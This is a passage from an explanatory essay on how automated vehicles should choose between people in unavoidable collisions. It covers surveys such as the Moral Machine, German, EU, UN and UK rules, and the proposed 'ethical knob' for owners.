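Nyholm and Smids, whose argument is discussed by Kauppinen and by Hübner and White, identify several differences between trolley cases and the programming of cars. Many people design a car's response in advance, the outcomes are uncertain, and real cases raise questions of responsibility that trolley cases leave out.

Designers choose in advance whom a vehicle will hit, which weakens any defence that relies on panic or on a driver's right to save their own life. They cannot treat everyone's prospects as equal, because cyclists as a group already know that they will be outside the car. This limits the support that Gogoll and Müller's argument seems to gain from the fact that nobody yet knows which individuals will be the victims.

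A programmer might also claim to have targeted nobody in particular. Santoni de Sio imagines Aisha, who programs a car to push another vehicle off a bridge if this is the only way to save everyone else in a pile-up. She does not know that the vehicle will contain a toddler. Santoni de Sio thinks this defence might protect her from a charge of intentional murder, but not from one of manslaughter.

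Uncertainty is most damaging to Leben's rule, because a small error in one person's estimated chance of survival can reverse the decision, regardless of what happens to everyone else. Uncertainty also makes an absolute ban on endangering uninvolved people impractical, since almost any evasive manoeuvre carries some risk to somebody. Hübner and White reply that constraints are more stable than calculations when outcomes are uncertain. This is true of a rule such as "do not enter an occupied pavement", which requires only a map and a detector, but a rule against adding danger to anyone still needs a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

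The point about responsibility makes it risky to apply verdicts from trolley cases to vehicle collisions, because every potential victim in a trolley case is innocent. It supports Kauppinen's view that responsibility matters morally, but it does not help a car detect who is responsible.

### Constraints, costs and combinations

The table shows how designers could put each position into a planner.

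| Position | Constraint | Cost to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | None | Everyone's expected harm, added together |
| Protecting the uninvolved | Add no danger above a set limit to people who would be safe if the car braked in its lane | Total expected harm |
| Responsibility | Do not move danger from a responsible person to someone who is not | Total expected harm, counting only sufficiently serious injuries |
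| Worst-off first | None | The greatest expected harm to any one person, then the next greatest |
| Ethical Valence Theory | Keep the passengers, or people of higher rank, below severe risk | Expected harm to the highest-ranked person, or to the passengers |
| No using people | Exclude manoeuvres that work only by hitting someone | Total expected harm |

Kauppinen's rule works poorly as a hard constraint, because responsibility comes in degrees and the car can only roughly estimate it. A weight that makes the risk to a responsible person count for less, as in the Munich planner, suits the rule better. The reduction must stay small enough that increasing the risk to that person never improves a manoeuvre's score.

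The worst-off rule needs no constraint, but it cannot use an ordinary sum. The solver has to minimise the largest harm first, then the next largest, and so on. The rule therefore has the same problem as a strict priority order, in that a tiny gain for one person outweighs any loss to people who are better off.

Unlike "never hit a person", a rule that protects the uninvolved can always be obeyed if braking in the lane is the baseline, because that manoeuvre adds no danger to anyone by definition. The planner can then minimise harm among the trajectories that satisfy the rule. A rule based on places, such as keeping off occupied pavements, may be impossible to obey if the car is already sliding towards a pavement.

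## Who sets the rules and weights

A planner that protects uninvolved people still needs a limit on how much it may endanger them, and a planner that adds up expected harm needs a weight for each person's injuries. If engineers chose these figures alone, they would be deciding how much danger millions of strangers must accept. Researchers have asked the public what automated cars should do, some governments have written partial answers into law, and some lawyers would leave the choice to the people in the car.

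### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015; final version in *Science*, 2016) reported six online surveys of about 1,900 American residents in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how manufacturers should program cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. Support depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one.

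In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave many points to a car that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten, but few to a car that swerves into one pedestrian to save one other. One person dies either way in the second case, so the low score suggests that people see something wrong with steering a car into someone who was safe. The deaths in the survey were certain, so it does not show whether people would accept a swerve that only lowers the expected harm.

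Participants approved of cars that minimise deaths but were less willing to own one. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Gogoll and Müller assumed the same pattern when they argued for a compulsory rule.

The participants did not want a compulsory rule either. Even when the car would save ten people, their average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law was about 40 out of 100. Their median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents. As an invented example, suppose that automated cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and that a harm-minimising crash rule would prevent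 another 30. If the rule delayed the cars by one month, about 830 more people would die, which is about as many as the rule would save in 28 years.

The evidence about what people would buy is weaker than the evidence about what they approve of. In 2015 almost none of the participants could have ridden in a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes at the start of a new public issue may not last. A passenger who hails a Waymo taxi also buys a journey rather than a car. The gap between approval and willingness to buy may be smaller when a car distributes risk instead of certain death. In a representative German survey that Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl published in 2024, participants choosing manoeuvres in everyday traffic were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

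### The Moral Machine

In 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan and others began a much larger project, a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 crashes in which an automated car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The groups varied in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, in whether they were inside the car, and in whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

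The researchers measured each preference as a difference in probability. For example, the probability that visitors spared a character was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, averaged over the scenarios' other features. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally, and weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving. The data therefore give little support to a strict rule against redirecting danger, although they fit Kauppinen's view that people who create a danger have a weaker claim to protection.

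Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents:

- **The Western group** contains North America and much of Europe.
- **The Eastern group** includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preferences for the young and for people of high status were weaker than elsewhere.
- **The Southern group** contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It favoured the young, women and fit people more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

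People in countries with individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger number. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harsher on pedestrians who crossed illegally. A design like the Munich planner gives less weight to harm suffered by a responsible person, and a reduction that seems fair in one country may seem excessive in another.

A designer cannot copy the website's numbers into a cost function, because they depend partly on which scenarios the researchers generate. Suppose every visitor always saves the larger group and considers age only when the groups are equal in size. If half the scenarios have equal groups, visitors spare the young in all of those and in half of the rest, or 75% of cases overall. They spare the old in the other 25%, and the measured preference is the difference, 0.50. If only a tenth of the scenarios have equal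 groups, visitors with the same values produce a preference of 0.10. The figure of 0.49 is therefore not the extra weight that people would give to a child's life.

Awad and colleagues also point out that their visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries. The scenarios stated with complete certainty who would die and what kind of person each victim was, which no planner can do.

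### Whether people want equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not ask the car to ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this made people appear to want unequal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples roughly representative of each country. One group had to choose which people a car should save, and the other could also choose to treat both kinds of people equally.

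When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% wanted equal treatment for children and old people. In a separate study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, sex and status.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality, because the unequal options mentioned killing while the equal one was described as treating lives equally. They argued that it would be just as accurate to say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In another study, Bigman and Gray had tested a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most participants still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness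 (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions, and 53.1% now preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

The reply also contained new data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. They could choose equality by putting a slider in the middle. Most still favoured the young, the larger number and people crossing legally, but the most common answer on sex, fitness and status was equality. These data have a weakness, because the website set each slider's starting position from the visitor's earlier forced choices, and visitors who wanted equality had to move it away from there. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern among visitors who moved each slider, but those visitors also started from the suggested position.

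The two groups of researchers agree more than their exchange suggests. Both found that people support saving the larger number, and that people reject a car that discriminates by sex, fitness or status when they can choose equal treatment instead. The groups disagree mainly about age, where the findings depend on the method.

### What a majority can settle

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made visitors choose between black and white people. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build cars that discriminate by race. Those who want to use survey results about age therefore have to explain why preferences about age should count morally when preferences about race would not.

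A majority may also vote on a danger that falls on someone else. In a country where most people drive and few cycle, a vote on how closely cars may pass cyclists could favour drivers even if everyone answered sincerely. A duty owed to each person is most useful here, because it holds however many people would benefit from breaching it.

Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers need to know public opinion because people will refuse to buy or tolerate vehicles whose rules they find offensive. They do not claim that the majority should decide. The risk of such rejection is a good reason to consult people and to explain an unpopular rule, but it does not show that the popular rule is right. Public preferences are better suited to questions with several morally acceptable answers, such as how much delay to accept for a smoother or more cautious ride.

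People may also give better answers when they have time to discuss the question. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation on safety principles, describes six workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, though they often found the phrase ambiguous. They tended to describe such driving by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, rather than by statistics or outcomes. This suggests that people may judge a vehicle by rules they can recognise as well as by its injury rate. However, the workshops covered the general standard of safety, not the choice between victims.

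### German rules on unavoidable collisions

German and European Union law limits the grounds on which a vehicle may choose between people, but does not settle whom it should hit. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules. In 2021, the German parliament put some of these ideas into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which sets technical requirements for vehicles that drive without a human driver. The table shows how each provision would work in a planner.

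| Provision | Requirement | Role in a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 7 | Accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people | Strict priority order |
| Rule 8 | Do not reduce a choice between one life and another to a general standard | No constraint or cost that a planner could compute |
| Rule 9, personal features | Make no distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | Constraint on the data that the cost function uses |
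| Rule 9, offsetting | Do not set victims off against one another | Constraint on adding up harm |
| Rule 9, numbers | General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | Permission to minimise |
| Rule 9, uninvolved people | People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved | Constraint on trajectories |
| Section 1e, harm | Have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm | Minimisation |
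| Section 1e, competing interests | Consider the importance of what is at stake, with human life highest | Strict priority for life, and weighing below it |
| Section 1e, personal characteristics | Use no further weighting by personal characteristics when lives are at risk | Constraint on the data that the cost function uses |
| Section 1e, traffic law | Move to a minimal-risk state if the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law | Constraint on trajectories |

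Unlike the constraints in earlier designs, which restrict where the car may go, the ban on personal features restricts what data the planner may use. A planner can always satisfy the ban by leaving that data out, so the ban never makes the planning problem infeasible.

The commission gave its reasons in rule 8. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not to blame. The commission thought that nobody could write such a judgement into a general program in advance, because it depends on the circumstances. But a car in a dilemma must do something, and if its software has no instruction for that case, it will take whichever action minimises its ordinary cost function. Rule 8 is a good reason to distrust a formula for choosing between lives, but the car still needs a default such as braking.

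Rule 9 is hardest to interpret on whether the number of victims may count, because it bans offsetting victims but allows programming that reduces the number of injuries. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a strict view of offsetting in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board. In its commentary, the commission distinguished that case from programming a car by the timing of the decision. If nobody yet knows who will be in danger, a program that reduces the number of victims may lower every road user's risk equally, which is in the interest even of those it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, but its members did not fully agree.

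That argument works only if the program lowers everyone's risk equally. If it protects groups of pedestrians by steering at lone cyclists, people who usually cycle alone can predict that they will be worse off. Awad and colleagues read rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Section 1e does not resolve the question either. A manufacturer could argue that the number of people is not a personal characteristic and that saving more people reduces harm, while an opponent could cite the airliner decision.

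In the street with the vans, the rules conflict. There is one person on each side, but swerving is less likely to injure anyone, so a program that reduces the expected number of injuries would swerve. The protection for uninvolved people forbids swerving if the cyclist counts as uninvolved. Rule 9 does not define "uninvolved", and the cyclist's status is as uncertain here as under Hübner and White's two tests. Section 1e omits this protection.

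Section 1e is more flexible about property damage than rule 7. Under rule 7, even a pedestrian's bruise outweighs any amount of property damage. Section 1e gives top priority only to human life, so a planner could weigh a minor injury against very large property damage. However, neither provision includes a probability threshold. Almost any collision with a person carries some risk of death, and a planner that gave absolute priority to every such risk would have the same difficulty as planners that follow other strict priority orders.

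### European recommendations and law

The European Commission's expert group, whose advice the Munich researchers followed, published 20 recommendations in 2020. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly how a vehicle behaves in an unavoidable crash, so it recommended judging that behaviour by how the vehicle distributes risk throughout its driving. In the group's view, a crash could be ethically acceptable if it resulted from a continuous effort to improve road safety and to reduce differences in safety between kinds of road users.

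Most moral choices in driving happen long before a crash, and this approach handles them well, but it does not guarantee an acceptable result in the crash itself. The Munich planner distributes risk continuously, but a designer who wants it to protect the cyclist in the street with the vans still has to add a constraint.

The expert group also recommended research into traffic rules that conflict with safety, to establish when authorities should change such a rule, when a vehicle should be free to break it, and when the vehicle should hand that decision to a person. Nick Reed, a member of the group, took this further with four colleagues in a 2021 article on breaking traffic rules for road safety. They discuss exceeding the speed limit and mounting the pavement as examples. They argue that the present rules do not suit automated vehicles, but that a separate traffic code for these vehicles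 would be inappropriate. They propose that governments, advised by citizens and other interested groups, define an "ethical goal function" that each vehicle uses to compare its options. One of the four colleagues, Leon Kester, helped to develop the goal functions described earlier.

A goal function could let a car mount an empty pavement to make room for an ambulance, even if no one had foreseen that exact situation. It would also treat breaking the law as a penalty to be weighed against other goals, a position Gerdes later gave up. A pedestrian can find out that cars may not drive on the pavement, but cannot easily work out when a weighted formula would allow it. A compromise would let the goal function override a rule only in listed circumstances, such as avoiding an imminent collision, and never when someone is on the pavement.

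The binding European rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Manufacturers must meet them to have a fully automated vehicle approved for driving in a defined area, for a fixed route between two points, or for automated parking. The vehicle must obey local traffic rules and give the highest priority to protecting human life. In an emergency it must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise the risk to its occupants and other road users. Two constraints then limit this minimisation:

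- When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics.
- The system must not subordinate the lives of people outside the vehicle to the lives of those inside.

The second constraint has no counterpart in section 1e. It rules out a planner that accounts only for its own passengers, like the "selfish" versions in the simulations, but it allows one that protects people outside the vehicle more than its passengers. It has no effect in the street with the vans, because the pedestrian and the cyclist are both outside the vehicle.

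Under the regulation, the vehicle should also take account of how vulnerable road users are, which can conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics. In the earlier example of a car hitting a pedestrian at 10 m/s, the Munich formula gives a speed change of 9.5 m/s for a 75 kg pedestrian and 9.8 m/s for a 25 kg child. A planner that estimated each person's weight would treat the child as slightly more vulnerable, and so favour the child because of a physical characteristic. The simplest way to satisfy both provisions is to distinguish pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants, but not individuals within those groups, though such a planner would underestimate the harm to children and old people.

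### The position in late 2026

The United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The same technical requirements appear in two documents, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, including those where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027.

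The UN rules require an autonomous vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, contrasts this approach with requiring every vehicle to reach a single performance figure. The manufacturer must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after release.

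AUTOCRYPT and Sidley describe no requirement that says how to choose between people in an unavoidable collision. The "competent and careful" standard would not settle the choice, because two careful drivers might reasonably choose differently in the street with the vans. People involved in the drafting did consider unavoidable collisions. A document listed by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* proposed no longer using a collision as an example of failing the requirements, since some collisions cannot be avoided, as when a road user suddenly appears in the vehicle's path. An earlier UN regulation, on lane keeping, is more specific about emergencies and sets conditions for swerving.

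Britain is preparing its own principles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The minister must have particular regard to them when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The government published a draft of ten principles in June 2026. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, reported that the consultation on the draft would run until 9 September and that a final version would go before Parliament in 2027.

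The sixth draft principle says that a vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, and minimise the potential for harm if a danger arises. It should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This limit would count against a fleet that reduced total injuries by moving danger onto cyclists, which harm minimisation alone would permit. The limit protects groups rather than individuals, so a car that swerved at one cyclist would not necessarily breach it if cyclists as a whole faced no disproportionate increase in risk.

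The draft does not rank the ten principles or define "disproportionate". Another principle requires vehicles to obey traffic law, and a car that must cross a solid line to avoid a child has to balance obeying the law against minimising harm. The government also declined to set a numerical safety target, partly because early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met it. Developers would therefore have to choose their own risk limits and defend them to the minister.

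The United States has no federal rule for manufacturers on how a vehicle should choose between people. Traffic codes, the duty of care and the defence of necessity apply instead, and these mostly come from the states. In a Federal Register notice (2026), the road safety agency acknowledged that many federal vehicle standards are based on the test methods and hardware of the 1970s and 1980s.

The UN vote does not change American law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the relevant agreement are expected to start the process of adopting some or all of a new global regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. In January 2026 the agency asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with existing American standards and how it would affect innovation.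 Even if the United States adopted the whole regulation, manufacturers would still have to choose between the pedestrian and the cyclist, unless Congress, a state or a court added a more specific rule.

### Letting owners choose

If governments don't set the weights, the people who use the cars could. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed this in 2017 with an "ethical knob". The user can turn it from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the passengers. The manufacturer provides the settings and makes sure the car follows them.

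A simple version gives the passengers' expected harm a weight k and everyone else's a weight 1 − k. Suppose a car can hit a wall, with an expected harm of 0.2 to its passenger, or a pedestrian, with an expected harm of 0.4. At the impartial setting of k = 0.5, the weighted harm is 0.10 for the wall and 0.20 for the pedestrian, so the car hits the wall. If the user raises k to 0.8, the weighted harm is 0.16 for the wall and 0.08 for the pedestrian, so the car hits the pedestrian. The car's choice changes at k = 2/3.

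The main argument for the knob is that human drivers already make such choices, and that a person whose life is at stake should not have to accept a company's view of its value. The knob would also make an identifiable person responsible for the choice. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of a manufacturer's crash rule is to blame for the harm it causes. It could be easier to justify blaming someone who had set a knob.

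But an owner who sets the knob to "egoistic" before a trip has as much time to think as an engineer, so lacks the excuse of a driver who panics. The owner also decides for people who have no say, including child passengers and pedestrians. If the surveys are right about what people would buy, many owners would choose the egoistic setting, and everyone would then face the more dangerous traffic that Gogoll and Müller predicted. Other road users would also find it harder to anticipate what a car will do if settings differ from car to car.

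The knob would make no difference in the street with the vans. Neither option endangers the passenger, so the knob multiplies both scores by 1 − k, and their order stays the same wherever the user sets it. Someone other than the user still has to decide between the pedestrian and the cyclist.

European law already appears to forbid the egoistic half of the range for the vehicles it covers, because the system may not put lives inside the vehicle above lives outside it. The altruistic half is easier to defend. An adult travelling alone could reasonably accept more danger to spare a pedestrian, just as a driver may choose to steer into a ditch. A regulator could permit a knob that starts at the impartial setting, turns only towards protecting others, and stays locked whenever the car carries a child or anyone else who has not agreed.
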